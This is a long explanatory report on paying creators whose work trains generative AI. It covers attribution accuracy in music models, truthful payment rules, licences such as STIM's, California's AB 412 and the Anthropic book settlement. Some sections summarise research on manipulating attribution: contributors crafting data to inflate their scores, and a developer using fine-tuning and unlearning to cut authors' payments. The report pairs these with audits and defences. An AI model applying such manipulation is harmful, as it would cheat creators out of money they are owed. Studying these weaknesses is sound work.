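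Competition might give platforms another reason to measure influence well. In a version of the model where platforms compete for exclusive licences, the one with the most precise scores wins the catalogue. A platform in second place gains nothing from better scores until it overtakes the leader, so it has little reason to make small improvements. In this version, however, platforms value a close match between payment and contribution, which a company that cared only about profit would not.

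### How noisy the scores are for music

Zhang and colleagues then measured informativeness in practice. They fine-tuned Stable Audio Open, an open model that generates sound, on 475 tracks by 22 artists, and repeated the fine-tuning 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. For 200 generated clips, they defined an artist's true contribution as the rise in loss when that artist was left out. The loss rose in 97.6 percent of cases, so the artists' music usually helped. They compared these results with the scores from EKFAC, which approximates the curvature of the loss, and D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for models of this type.

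| | EKFAC | D-TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with true contributions | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| Average ordinary correlation | 0.188 | 0.177 |
| Artists with a signal-to-noise ratio above 0.1 | 11 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Artists with a signal-to-noise ratio above 1 | 0 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Artists whose scores fell when their true contribution rose | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Median size of the scores relative to true contributions | 7,966 | 5.25 |

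Zhang and colleagues treat a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 as the threshold for royalties. The median artist's ratio was about 0.05. Only one artist passed the threshold, and only when influence was scored with D-TRAK. With a risk aversion of 2, even that artist's contract would have been mainly a fee. The artist's catalogue of 31 classical tracks appears to be the one for which EKFAC's scores moved in the wrong direction, so switching from D-TRAK to EKFAC could turn the best candidate for royalties into one of the worst.

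The two methods ranked the artists about equally well, but EKFAC's scores were typically about 1,500 times as large. Dividing a fixed pool in proportion to the scores cancels this factor only if it is the same for every artist. If a method overstates one artist's contribution 8,000 times and another's 4,000 times, the first artist receives twice as much for the same contribution. The platform could correct each artist's scores separately, but it would first have to retrain the model without each artist, which attribution methods are supposed to avoid.

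The second experiment used a language model that writes musical notes, fine-tuned on melodies and harmonies from 100 artists. Zhang and colleagues again retrained the model without each artist's music in turn and examined 500 outputs. No artist reached the threshold with either LoGra or TRAK, and signal-to-noise ratios were about a tenth of what royalties would require. LoGra clearly performed better than TRAK. The two methods' scores differed in scale by a factor of about ten trillion.

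*Computational Copyright* used the same kind of model and the same music collection but reached a more optimistic conclusion. It concluded from LoGra's rank correlation of 0.41 that attribution was a workable basis for royalties. But its test checked whether scores could predict the combined effect of removing many pieces, and it ignored the sizes of the scores. A contract with one artist needs a reliable figure for that artist, so the later test is closer to what a payment scheme would require.

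The later test may also make the methods look worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the audio model only once without each artist, so chance differences between training runs also affected the contributions they treated as true. For most artists, 200 clips were also too few to tell a weak correlation from none. Better measurements might raise the signal-to-noise ratios somewhat, but in Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the audio scores would need ratios 25 to 40 times as high to achieve half of the possible benefit of perfect attribution. Current scores achieve about a tenth of that benefit.

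For now, their framework therefore recommends something close to the music industry's blanket licences, in which a fixed fee covers a whole catalogue. No comparable measurement exists for a large language model trained on text, where a single author's signal would probably be even weaker.

### Paying for models, effort and prompts

*AME* divides the revenue from a generated image among the training images, the models, the people who built or combined the models, and the prompt. It traces the image back through the stages that produced it. For example, one person may have trained a model on photographs, a second may have merged it with two other models, and a third may have written a prompt for the merged model.

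At each stage, *AME* calculates Shapley values for the contributors. The utility of a group is the similarity between the final image and the images that the group could produce without the others, as measured by software that compares content and style. *AME* then weights contributions from one, two and three stages back at about 90, 84 and 80 percent of a direct contribution, and scales the values so that they add up to 1.

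Licences determine who receives each contributor's share:

payment to a rights holder = revenue × sum, over sources, of (source's contribution × holder's percentage of that source) + fixed fees

If an image earns $1,000 and a set of photographs contributed 10 percent, the set's share is $100. If the photographer is entitled to 60 percent of that share, the photographer receives $60, and the other $40 might go to an agency. If the photographer has also licensed another picture for a fixed fee of $20, the photographer's total is $80.

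Because almost any two images are a little alike, an irrelevant model would earn something each time it joined a very small group. *AME* cuts such gains by 99 percent if what the contributor produces alone is not similar enough to the final image. *AME* tested this on a picture made with a merged model that included a part for clay animation, a style that hardly appeared in the picture. It compared the results with the average judgement of 100 volunteers.

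| Contributor at this stage | Equal shares | Ordinary Shapley value | *AME* | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of a man's face | 25% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model for clay animation | 25% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 1% |
| Base model for an ancient style | 25% | 23.4% | 25.1% | 27% |
| Work of combining the models | 25% | 63.1% | 64.3% | 62% |

The match is close partly because the researchers chose the similarity threshold, the size of the penalty and the weights of the stages that agreed best with human judgements. Agreement with volunteers also isn't evidence of causal influence, since people can judge only what they see. The ordinary Shapley value already came close to the volunteers' judgement, except for the clay animation model.

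The largest share went to the person who combined the models, partly because *AME* counts a base model without anyone's work on it as producing nothing when it evaluates incomplete groups. A different assumption, such as letting the base model generate images with default settings, would probably move money from that person to the base model's owner.

*AME* offers a way to pay the owners of images used for fine-tuning, though its tests used only ten images for each style. It treats the base model as a separate contributor, so the people whose pictures trained that model would receive money only if the model's owner passed some on. The same would be true for people whose writing was scraped to pre-train a language model.

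## How contributors and developers can shift the payments

A payment rule gives people a reason to change whatever it measures. Sellers can misstate what it costs them to share data, contributors can alter the data, and developers can alter the model. A rule is incentive-compatible if nobody gains by doing any of these things. *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) uses the narrower term "truthful" for a market in which each participant does best by offering their real valuation. A common way to build a truthful market is a reverse auction, in which sellers compete to supply a buyer.

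### Misstated costs

A publisher who licenses an archive may have to scan it, remove personal details and accept losing readers to a chatbot. Only the publisher knows how much this costs, so a developer who wants to choose suppliers sensibly has to ask the publisher.

Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, studied a market in which sellers report their costs and a platform decides how much data to take from each. The platform maximises

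buyers' gains in model performance − sellers' reported costs

They show that leave-one-out and Shapley payments both give sellers a reason to misreport.

For example, suppose contributors A and B hold the same material, worth $60 to the developer, and contributor C's material adds $40. Sharing costs A $20, B $35 and C $10. The developer needs only one copy of the material A and B both hold, so if everyone is honest it takes A's and C's.

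Under Shapley payments, A receives $30 and keeps $10 after its costs. If A instead reports a cost of $40, the developer takes B's copy. A's Shapley value is still $30, because its material would still be worth $60 to a group without B. A collects $30 without delivering anything, and B receives $30 for material that costs $35 to share. The data costs $15 more to share than necessary, and B also has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

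Under leave-one-out payments, A receives nothing because B could replace it. A would lose $20 by reporting its true cost, so it does better to overstate that cost and stay out.

A developer could refuse to pay for data it doesn't take, but this reverses the problem by giving sellers a reason to understate their costs. If the developer calculates Shapley values only for the sellers it has chosen, whoever supplies the shared material receives $60. B could then report a cost of $19, replace A and keep $25 after paying its real costs. A would have to respond by reporting an even lower cost.

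Fan and colleagues give a more general reason for the leave-one-out case, in a market where sellers can supply any amount. When a seller reports a slightly higher cost, its profit changes at the rate

(reported cost − true cost) × change in its own supply + sum, over the other sellers, of (their reported cost × change in their supply)

The first term is zero if the seller reports honestly, but the second usually isn't, because the platform adjusts what it buys from everyone else. If the other sellers supply more, the buyer's model improves, and the leave-one-out payment credits that improvement to the seller who overstated its cost, although the others bore the expense.

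In a simulation, one buyer estimated an average from three sellers' estimates. A seller whose true cost was 5 earned the most by reporting a cost of 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments. In the Shapley case, the false report raised the combined cost to the buyer and sellers by only about 8 percent.

### Payments that reward honest reports

Economists solved this problem for ordinary auctions decades ago. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, pays a seller for the difference its presence makes to everyone else:

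payment to *j* = (buyers' gains − other sellers' costs, with *j*) − (buyers' gains − other sellers' costs, without *j*)

With A in the market, the developer's $100 gain minus C's $10 cost leaves $90. Without A, the developer would take B's copy, which leaves 100 − 10 − 35 = $55. A receives the $35 difference and keeps $15 after its costs. The same calculation gives C (100 − 20) − (60 − 20) = $40, and B receives nothing. The developer pays $75 in total for data worth $100.

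A can't improve on this by lying, because its report determines only whether the developer takes its copy, not the price. A receives $35 if it reports any figure below $35, and nothing if it reports a higher one. B could displace A by reporting $15, but it would then receive $20 for material that costs it $35 to share.

| Payment rule | A's payment if honest | A's profit if honest | A's profit if it reports $40 |
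|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $0 | −$20 | $0 |
| Shapley | $30 | $10 | $30 |
| VCG | $35 | $15 | $0 |

The other classical rule, from the economist Roger Myerson, pays a seller its reported cost for what it sells, plus an amount for each higher cost at which it would still have made a sale:

payment = reported cost × amount sold + integral, over all higher reported costs, of the amount it would have sold

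Seller A reported $20 and would still have made the sale with any report up to $35, so it again receives 20 + 15 = $35. Fan and colleagues prove that Myerson's payments are the smallest that keep sellers honest while ensuring that none of them loses money. They also prove that the two rules give the same payments when nothing restricts how much the platform can take from each seller. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, had already used Myerson's payments in an auction for data.

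However, truthful payments depend on the cost of the alternatives, not on influence. A receives $35 because B's copy would have cost that much. If B found a way to share its copy for $22, A's payment would drop to $22, although A's material would be just as useful. If B left the market, A would receive $60. Someone who owned both copies would therefore gain by hiding one of them, even though neither A nor B could gain by lying about its cost.

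The rule also does little to help people whose text developers have already scraped. Sharing a finished blog post costs its author almost nothing, and the same is true of most posts that could replace it, so competition between authors would push truthful payments close to zero. These rules suit new licences for archives that are costly to supply.

Calculating the payments also takes a lot of computation. VCG requires the value of a model trained without each seller's data, so it needs the same retraining as leave-one-out. Myerson's rule requires working out what the platform would have bought from each seller at every higher cost the seller could have reported. Fan and colleagues applied the rules to a market for pre-training data, but they trained no model. They used a formula that predicts a language model's loss from the proportions of data it trains on, and they chose the formula's coefficients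 at random.

Computational shortcuts can remove the incentive to be honest. *Data Auctions for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) considers buyers who bid for data that a language model looks up while answering. Payments can make honest bidding the best strategy if the method of allocating data is monotone, which roughly means that a higher bid never gets a bidder less. Almost all the natural approximate methods violated this condition, including the paper's first algorithm. Correcting that algorithm's output restored the incentive and kept the guarantee of at least 63 percent of the best possible result. A developer who replaced retraining with influence scores would need a similar proof before assuming that sellers report honestly.

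### When the developer's value is private

These results assume that everyone knows how much the data improves the buyer's model and what the improvement is worth. In practice the developer knows both best, and it can pay less by understating them. If the developer persuaded the platform that C's material added only $30 of value, C's VCG payment would fall from $40 to $30.

Getting both sides to report honestly at once is harder. Suppose an archive is worth $10 to a developer and costs its publisher $4 to share. A rule that charges the developer the publisher's reported cost and pays the publisher the developer's reported value would give neither a reason to lie. But it would collect $4 and pay out $10, so someone else would have to cover the remaining $6.

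Fan and colleagues prove that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable when both sides have private information. No rule can always keep everyone honest, leave nobody worse off and run without a subsidy while also producing the most beneficial trades. A rule with the first three properties can lose nearly all the potential benefit. In their extreme case, a seller has exactly the data a buyer needs and could share it for free, yet no trade takes place.

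The difficulty is smaller if the developer's gain is public. Several developers can then split the payment for a dataset in proportion to how much it improves each one's model. Fan and colleagues show that every developer is better off under this split if the data has diminishing returns. They have no solution for data that is worth more together, such as the two halves of a set of translations.

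Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for institutions that supply language-model training data, such as those facing legal or privacy constraints. It aims to make honesty each provider's best choice whatever the others do, leave no provider worse off, and keep payments within the money collected. It also rewards data for its quality and for how much it helps the model learn. Even if providers reported their costs honestly, the reward for helping the model learn would be vulnerable if someone could manipulate how that help is measured.

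### Data made to score well

Besides copying data or splitting it over several accounts, contributors can alter the data itself to raise their pay. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of manipulation. As *FU-AUTHOR* explains, one of the paper's methods, the Outlier attack, works because attribution methods tend to give high scores to examples that the model predicts badly.

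Contributors can make money by exploiting the problem of large gradients described earlier. A filter is an awkward fix because a text can be hard for a model to predict for good or bad reasons. A garbled page and the only guide to repairing a certain loom may both have large gradients. Discarding everything unusual would remove some manipulated data, but also some of the most original writing.

Gao, Hui and colleagues (*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, 2026) tested manipulation in a different setting, federated learning. Participants such as hospitals keep their data, train a shared model on it locally and send the resulting parameter changes to a central server. The server combines the changes and scores each participant's contribution, in this case with a version of the Shapley value.

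The experiments tested each of three image classifier designs on each of three collections of small images. Ten participants each held about 3,000 images from only some of the categories. One participant, usually the one that ranked last when everyone was honest, added a small number of synthetic images to its training data. It could not see the others' data or alter the server's calculations.

In all nine combinations, the manipulator rose from tenth place to somewhere between second and seventh. In the most successful case, its share of the total score rose from 5.5 to 16.8 percent. The ranks are more reliable than the shares, which depend on how Gao and colleagues rescaled negative scores. Simpler tricks, such as mislabelling images or sending random noise, did much worse. They never lifted the participant above seventh place, and they reduced the model's accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage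 points.

Gao and colleagues describe the model's accuracy as preserved, which is only roughly true. It fell in six of the nine combinations, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and rose in the other three, by up to 7.1. Where accuracy rose, it is unclear whether this was manipulation, because the rule pays for added accuracy. But the synthetic images came from a generator that had already learned from similar pictures, so the participant may have collected money for what the generator had learned from other people's images.

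The manipulation helped weak contributors most. Participants who already ranked near the top gained little, probably because their data covered what the server was rewarding. The manipulation also worked with 7, 12 and 15 participants, and a test with leave-one-out scores gave a similar result.

A standard defence against sabotage, which discards parameter changes that look unlike everyone else's, almost never discarded the manipulator's. Picking one of the ten participants at random in each round would have caught the manipulator more often. The defence is meant to find participants who damage the model, and the manipulator mostly did not damage it. Gao and colleagues knew of no defence designed to protect participants' scores in federated learning.

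Gao and colleagues also adapted Wang, Hu and colleagues' two methods, the Outlier attack and the Shadow attack. Both had raised scores effectively when a single developer trained on everyone's data. In the federated setting, they lifted a last-placed participant to eighth and sixth place, while Gao and colleagues' own method lifted it to fourth. An attack that works against one way of training and scoring may therefore work poorly against another, and the same is probably true of defences.

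Developers usually train large language models on text they have gathered in one place, so an ordinary author has no parameter changes to manipulate. An author with one blog post among billions would also struggle to tell whether editing the post had raised its score. A large publisher that received detailed monthly payment statements could learn much more from trial and error.

### Training that lowers authors' scores

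The developer has more control than any contributor, because it decides how to train the model. *FU-AUTHOR*, a workshop paper from Dartmouth College, tested whether a developer could use this control to pay authors less without breaking any rules.

The method depends on gradients shrinking in proportion to 1 − *p* as the model's probability *p* for the right token rises. Suppose a novel and an old copyright-free book both start with *p* = 0.5. The developer trains the model further on the novel until *p* reaches 0.9, so this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The developer then makes the model partly forget the free book, which lowers *p* to 0.2 and raises the factor to 0.8. If nothing else about the gradients changed, the free book's would now be eight times as large as the novel's, and a gradient-based score could be higher for the free book even though the model knows it less well.

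Both steps have ordinary uses. Developers fine-tune models on good writing to improve them, and they remove unwanted material through unlearning, which deliberately worsens a model's predictions on chosen data. A developer could therefore deny that it was trying to reduce anyone's pay. A developer could also underpay authors unintentionally by training harder on their books.

The researchers made the conditions favourable to authors. An independent attributor had authentic copies of all the books, chose the attribution method and examined the model that had produced the text. The developer could not change the data, substitute another model or see any influence scores. Dropping the authors' books did not count as success, since the aim was to keep using them while paying less.

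The model, a version of NanoGPT with about 11 million parameters, predicts text one character at a time. The researchers trained it on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a library of copyright-free works. They treated five of the books as free for the developer to use and the other 15 as belonging to authors who were owed money, then repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books.

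The model continued 200 excerpts, ten from each book. At each of five points in a continuation, the attributor split the payment equally among the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores. An example ranked 1,001st earned nothing. Authors received the part of each dollar that went to examples from their 15 books, and the developer kept the rest.

| Training after the original model | Correct predictions on authors' text | Continuations matched to the right book | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra |
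|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 67.4% | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Fine-tuning on authors' books | 60.5% | 82.4% | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| Fine-tuning and mild unlearning of free books | 58.0% | 79.2% | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| Fine-tuning and stronger unlearning | 48.4% | 82.1% | $0.26 | $0.60 |

In the strongest case, authors lost 62.5 percent of their pay under TRAK and 16.7 percent under LoGra. The losses were uneven, and the worst-affected author's share fell from 13 cents to 1 cent under TRAK and from 11 to 6 cents under LoGra. In a separate demonstration with two scripts, *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, George Lucas's share of the payment for a *Star Wars*-like passage fell from 45 to 10 cents under TRAK.

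The starting share of 72 cents is close to the 75 cents that authors would receive if every book supplied the same number of paid examples, so it is weak evidence that the original scores identified whose work mattered. The experiment shows that a developer can shift the payments, but it provides less evidence about how fair they were beforehand.

### Whether the model kept its value

*FU-AUTHOR* concludes that the developer got relatively more value from the authors' books while paying less for them. Its evidence is that another language model, GPT-4o, when asked which book each continuation most resembled, picked the right one more often after every version of the extra training.

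But the model became worse at predicting unseen passages from the authors' books. Its accuracy dropped from 68.1 to 48.4 percent in the strongest case, and even fine-tuning alone reduced it to 60.5 percent. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the model fit its training passages too closely. That would also explain the judge's verdict, since text that repeats an author's characteristic names and phrases is easy to recognise even if the model has learned less about how the author writes.

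The experiment therefore supports a limited version of the claim. The extra training preserved a recognisable style and reduced the payment, but it also made the model worse on a basic measure of ability. The accuracy figures cover only the authors' books. Unlearning presumably also made the model worse on the free books, where a commercial developer would want to preserve its performance.

Whether the trade would be profitable depends on the size of the payment pool. If the pool is 10 percent of revenue, mild unlearning under TRAK would save the developer a quarter of the pool, or 2.5 percent of revenue. That saving would not justify a visibly worse product. The trade would be more attractive if the same unlearning did less damage to larger models, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

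The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one very small model, two attribution methods, and English novels, plays and scripts. Despite the paper's broad title, they say they are not arguing that every attribution-based payment scheme gives developers the wrong incentive. They plan experiments with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters and leave defences to future work.

There is some earlier evidence that developers can manipulate influence scores. *FU-AUTHOR* discusses a 2026 paper by Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, who altered simple classifiers to raise the influence of chosen training examples. Their attack used full knowledge of the attribution method. The NanoGPT developer did not know the method, so keeping it secret would not have protected the authors.

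### Scoring an earlier copy of the model

One possible defence is to score a checkpoint saved before the developer began fine-tuning and unlearning, because nothing the developer did afterwards could change those scores. The GPT-2 experiments by Zhang, Deng and colleagues give this approach some support, since scores from the model before fine-tuning predicted the results of retraining slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model did.

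However, the earlier copy didn't produce the answers that users paid for. Measuring influence on it would also leave out contributions to post-training, where a small set of specialised texts can matter a great deal. And once developers knew which checkpoint was used for the measurement, they could move the extra training on authors' books to an earlier stage.

An attributor could make this harder by requiring the developer to deposit copies of the model throughout training and choosing several at random afterwards. Computing the gradients would cost about $1.4 million per copy, by the earlier estimate for Olmo 3's pre-training data and an 8-billion-parameter model.

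Correcting scores for gradient size might help while using fewer resources, since the method depends on making some gradients larger than others. *FU-AUTHOR* did not test this. The correction could itself be unfair, as with the book chapter and the blog post that received equal scores despite very different effects.

### Fixing the authors' share

The developer in *FU-AUTHOR* gains because it keeps any money attributed to free books. A contract could remove this incentive by fixing the total share that goes to authors and using influence scores only to divide that share among them. If authors always received 72 cents of each dollar, making the free books look influential would not save the developer any money.

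This is probably the simplest way to deal with the incentive in the experiment, and it doesn't require better attribution. But the developer could still shift money from one author to another, and would have a reason to if it owned a publisher or had promised some authors better terms. Contributors would also compete more directly, since anyone who raised their own score would take money from the rest.

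Fixing each author's share in advance would also remove these incentives, at least until the next negotiation, but payments would no longer respond to measured influence. One compromise is to recalculate shares every few years, using the most careful methods available, and keep them constant in between. Manipulation would still be profitable during the measurement period, but an auditor could concentrate on that period.

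### Checks that look for self-interest

An auditor could also retrain a smaller copy of the model without a few randomly chosen catalogues and compare the results with the scores. This test measures how the model behaves, so a large gradient cannot by itself make a catalogue look important. The auditor would also have to repeat the developer's post-training, and chance differences between training runs would limit the check to large catalogues.

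An audit deters manipulation only if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. If a developer could save $46,000 of a $100,000 pool and an audit had a one in ten chance of catching the manipulation, the penalty would have to exceed $460,000. Developers can have innocent reasons for fine-tuning and unlearning, so a contract that required proof of bad intent would rarely produce a penalty. A contract that made the developer correct any large underpayment, whatever the reason, would be easier to enforce.

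*FU-AUTHOR* recommends testing every new payment scheme on the assumption that authors, developers and users all follow the rules and pursue their ordinary interests. A scheme's designers could ask one team to train a model that performs well while keeping payments to authors as low as possible, and another team to calculate those payments. They could then report how much performance the first team gave up for each reduction in pay. With mild unlearning, the developer in the NanoGPT experiment gave up 10 percentage points of accuracy and cut authors' pay by 36 percent under TRAK and 15 percent under LoGra. On this evidence LoGra is the safer of the two, although a result from one tiny model is weak support for a contract.

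A similar test for contributors would measure how much extra pay they could obtain by altering their data, and what it would cost them. Such tests can only rule out strategies someone thought to try, whereas the VCG rule comes with a proof that no one can gain by misreporting their costs. The tests would also need to run over several rounds of payment, because a real developer, unlike the NanoGPT developer, would see each bill and could adjust its training before the next.

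## Payment schemes in use and proposed, with and without attribution

Many of the problems with measuring influence disappear when an AI system looks up documents while answering, because the software can record which ones it fetched. Training leaves no such record, so payment for training data has to rely on estimates of influence or on a rule that doesn't need them.

### Retrieval and training

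In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and copies the most relevant passages into the model's prompt before the model answers. The developer can log every document the system fetches and pay for each fetch. At 2 cents a fetch, a newspaper whose articles the system fetched 50,000 times in a month would earn $1,000.

A log of the articles a system fetched doesn't show which ones affected the answer, since the system may fetch five and draw on only one. But the developer can test an article's effect by removing it from the prompt and generating the answer again. This leave-one-out test requires no retraining and takes about as much compute as generating one more answer. Like other leave-one-out tests, it can miss an article's influence when another article contains the same information.

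Publishers can check part of the log themselves, because their own servers record each visit when the system fetches pages live. If the system uses a stored copy, the publisher has to trust the developer's count or send an auditor.

Retrieval fees don't reach most of the people whose text went into pre-training. When a chatbot writes a sonnet or explains fractions from what it learned in training, it retrieves nothing, so nobody earns a fee. These fees could also encourage a developer to train on an archive once and then stop retrieving from it. A publisher that sells access for retrieval therefore needs separate terms for training.

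### Music licences that use attribution

In September 2025 STIM, the Swedish collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, announced a licence agreement with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make AI-generated songs. A collecting society licenses its members' works together and shares out the fees. Desmarais (2025) reported that the deal covered 100,000 artists and that Songfox would use Sureel's technology to trace generated music back to human-made works. According to *Sweden's STIM has launched the world's first AI license* (Music Business Worldwide), STIM began with two start-ups and will offer the licence to any AI company that meets its criteria.

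STIM splits the fee for training equally among all the works in the licence. It divides the fee for generated music according to which works influenced the output, as measured by attribution. Where attribution isn't reliable enough, STIM divides this fee according to how the AI service used the works in its training data.

Suppose a service licenses 10,000 songs and pays $50,000 for training and $20,000 for its output. Each song earns an equal $5 share of the training fee. A song with 1 percent of the measured influence on the output earns another $200, and a song with no measured influence earns nothing more. An error in the influence scores could cost a songwriter the second payment but not the first.

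STIM's *License for AI services* requires the AI company to use an attribution provider that the licensor has approved. The provider reports which recordings and songs influenced the generated music and how much. The company needs a new licence whenever it retrains the model, which gives STIM a chance to renegotiate. It must also label its output as AI-generated and keep that output from reducing royalties for conventional music.

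Neither the licence terms nor STIM's explanation of the payments gives royalty rates, the sums paid so far or any test of the scores' accuracy. They also don't say when attribution becomes too unreliable to use, although that decision could affect who receives a lot of money. STIM calls attribution relatively new and untested, and initially requires monthly reports to evaluate the technology.

*STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, an announcement from CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, described the licence's revenues as auditable in real time. An auditor who had the attribution scores could confirm that STIM had divided the money according to them, but not that the scores were accurate.

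The scores in the music experiments described earlier were noisy, which supports STIM's caution. Noisy scores are a reason to prefer fixed fees, and STIM's equal split of the training money works much like a fixed fee. Sureel's method may be more accurate, but a comparable retraining test would be needed to show that.

Canada is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 SOCAN (2026), which represents more than 200,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers, announced that it would work with Musical AI, a company that analyses AI-generated music and assesses the influence of recordings and compositions separately. This matters because a generated track might take its melody from one person's work and its sound from another's. SOCAN wants all AI use of music to be opt-in. It named Musical AI as an approved partner but did not mention payments in the announcement.

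A SOCAN project will explore whether attribution is accurate and reliable enough to support payment, according to SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators*. The first pilot uses publicly available AI-generated music, and SOCAN will ask members for explicit permission before any test involving their data.

This design makes accuracy hard to judge. AI companies rarely disclose which music they trained on, so the testers may have no correct answers to compare with the scores. If Musical AI has only the finished audio, it can measure resemblance but not causal influence, and *Computational Copyright* found almost no relationship between the two. The pilot would be more informative if it included a model trained both with and without certain catalogues.

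SOCAN Magazine also argues that creators can't be paid without attribution. Royalties based on influence do require it, but STIM's training fee is paid for every work in the licence, without attribution. A year before STIM, the German collecting society GEMA introduced a licensing model for generative AI. GEMA's *Two components* describes a share of royalties for training, generating songs and using the generated music.

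No comparable scheme seems to be operating for training on text. Such a scheme is easier to administer for music because collecting societies already have records of who owns many songs, and each registered song has a standard code that the attribution provider can include in its report. Web pages have no similar register of owners.

### What outside checking needs

A songwriter who receives an influence score of 0.3 percent can't verify it without records of the training data, access to the model, and an attributor independent of the company that pays.

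The records have to show which works the developer used, in how many copies and at which stage of training. They also have to cover everyone else's works, because a song's influence depends on what the model learned from other songs. Gradient methods need the model's parameters, and the more accurate ones also need the training settings and copies of the model saved during training. The attributor should choose the method before seeing any results, and compare some of the scores with the effect of retraining the model.

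Under STIM's licence, the society knows which songs it supplied, and the AI company can't choose an attribution provider without approval. But the published terms don't require the company to disclose its other training data or to give the provider the model's parameters. They also don't settle who pays the provider, which could matter if the provider depended on the AI company for future business.

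Contributors without a licence usually lack even the records. California requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, but according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a copyright owner can find out whether a model was trained on a specific work only by filing a lawsuit.

The final version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would have let copyright owners send a developer the registration numbers of their works. The developer would then have had 30 days to search its training data for exact or substantially similar copies, including cropped or reformatted ones, and send back a list of what it found.

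Each further day of delay would count as a separate violation, with damages of at least $1,000, so a 60-day delay could cost $60,000. The owner would first have to give 30 days' notice, and a developer that corrected the violation within that time would avoid the claim.

The bill did not become law. A Senate committee held it back on 13 August 2026, and the two-year legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

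The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had called the task impossible. In a letter about the May version, EFF (2026) pointed out that the US Copyright Office offers no automated mass search and registers many photographs and newspapers in groups, with little information about each item. A single website may hold millions of posts whose owners nobody can identify.

The final version partly addresses this objection because it requires the owner to identify the works first. But a registration number doesn't include a copy of the photograph or article, and owners would not have had to supply one in a form suitable for training. The developer could ask for other necessary information but might still struggle to work out what to search for.

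EFF also expected the cost to favour large companies over independent developers, and noted that copyright owners had already brought more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies. According to the committee's analysis, however, many artists can't afford to sue. Other opponents feared that developers would have to reveal proprietary information. An independent auditor who searched the data in confidence could reduce that risk, but not the cost to developers.

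Another dispute was whether federal copyright law allows such a state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no explicit conflict, because the bill would neither forbid training nor require payment for it. The committee was less sure how a court would rule on the argument that the bill indirectly obstructs federal law.

Even if it had passed, the bill would have done little for most web authors. It covered works registered with the Copyright Office and some old sound recordings, which left out nearly all blog posts and forum answers. A list of works would also show only that the developer had used them, not how much they had influenced the model. But it would provide most of the evidence needed for a scheme that pays a flat sum per work.

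### Licences and equal payments

Schemes that measure no influence still have to settle how much money there is and who receives it.

| Scheme | What sets the total | How it reaches contributors | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated licence | Bargaining between a developer and a large owner | By contract, if at all | Most small contributors |
| Anthropic authors' settlement | Bargaining, with a court's approval | Equal sum per claimed book | Owners of books not on the list |
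| Contributor fund | The platform | By the platform's own rule | People who don't supply the platform |
| Levy on AI revenue | Lawmakers | Through collecting societies | Probably many authors who belong to no society |
| Compensation for lost profits | The size of the losses | According to each creator's loss | People with no sales to lose |

The price of a negotiated licence depends on what each side can do without one. The committee's analysis gives two examples from court cases. Meta tried to license books from several publishers, found this harder than expected, and took copies from pirate libraries instead. Ross Intelligence, a legal AI start-up, asked to license material from the legal database Westlaw, which refused. Ross then bought legal memos derived from Westlaw's summaries, and a federal court ruled that this was not fair use. An appeals court heard the case in June 2026. Developers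 who expect to lose such cases have more reason to pay for licences.

A settlement can pay people who would never have got a licensing deal of their own. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A federal court gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. AP (2026) put the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books.

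By September, owners had claimed 449,731 of the books, according to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), a court filing by the authors' lawyers. After fees and expenses, about $991 million was available for the first distribution, or $2,203.56 per book. Anthropic still owed $450 million plus interest, due by 25 September 2027 or sooner if the company raised enough money. This payment should add roughly $930 per book.

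According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, that authors were receiving them.

The equal sum doesn't reflect influence. After the fair-use ruling described earlier, the case depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books. AP reported that Anthropic had trained Claude on the pirated copies. But according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic stated that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training data of any model it had released commercially.

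Under Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, a book can earn about $3,000 even if the pirated copy never influenced a commercial model. Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of printed books, and the settlement pays nothing for training on those.

The amount came from bargaining over legal risk. The court noted that $3,000 was four times the legal minimum of $750 for an infringed work, although the maximum is $150,000. It also warned that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing.

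Equal payment is much simpler than attribution, but someone still has to decide who owns the rights to each book. Self-published authors who own their rights get the full amount. For a traditionally published book, the author gets half by default. If the claimants for a book disagree, payment waits until they agree or a court-appointed official decides.

Owners whose books are not on the list receive nothing but keep their right to sue. Authors who are paid can still sue over Claude's output or over anything Anthropic did after 25 August 2025.

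Paying per work suits a closed list of existing books because nobody can add titles to earn more. It does mean that an author of twenty short children's books receives twenty times as much as the author of one long history. In a continuing scheme for web pages, publishers could raise their pay by splitting pages or generating new ones.

### Who receives the fees

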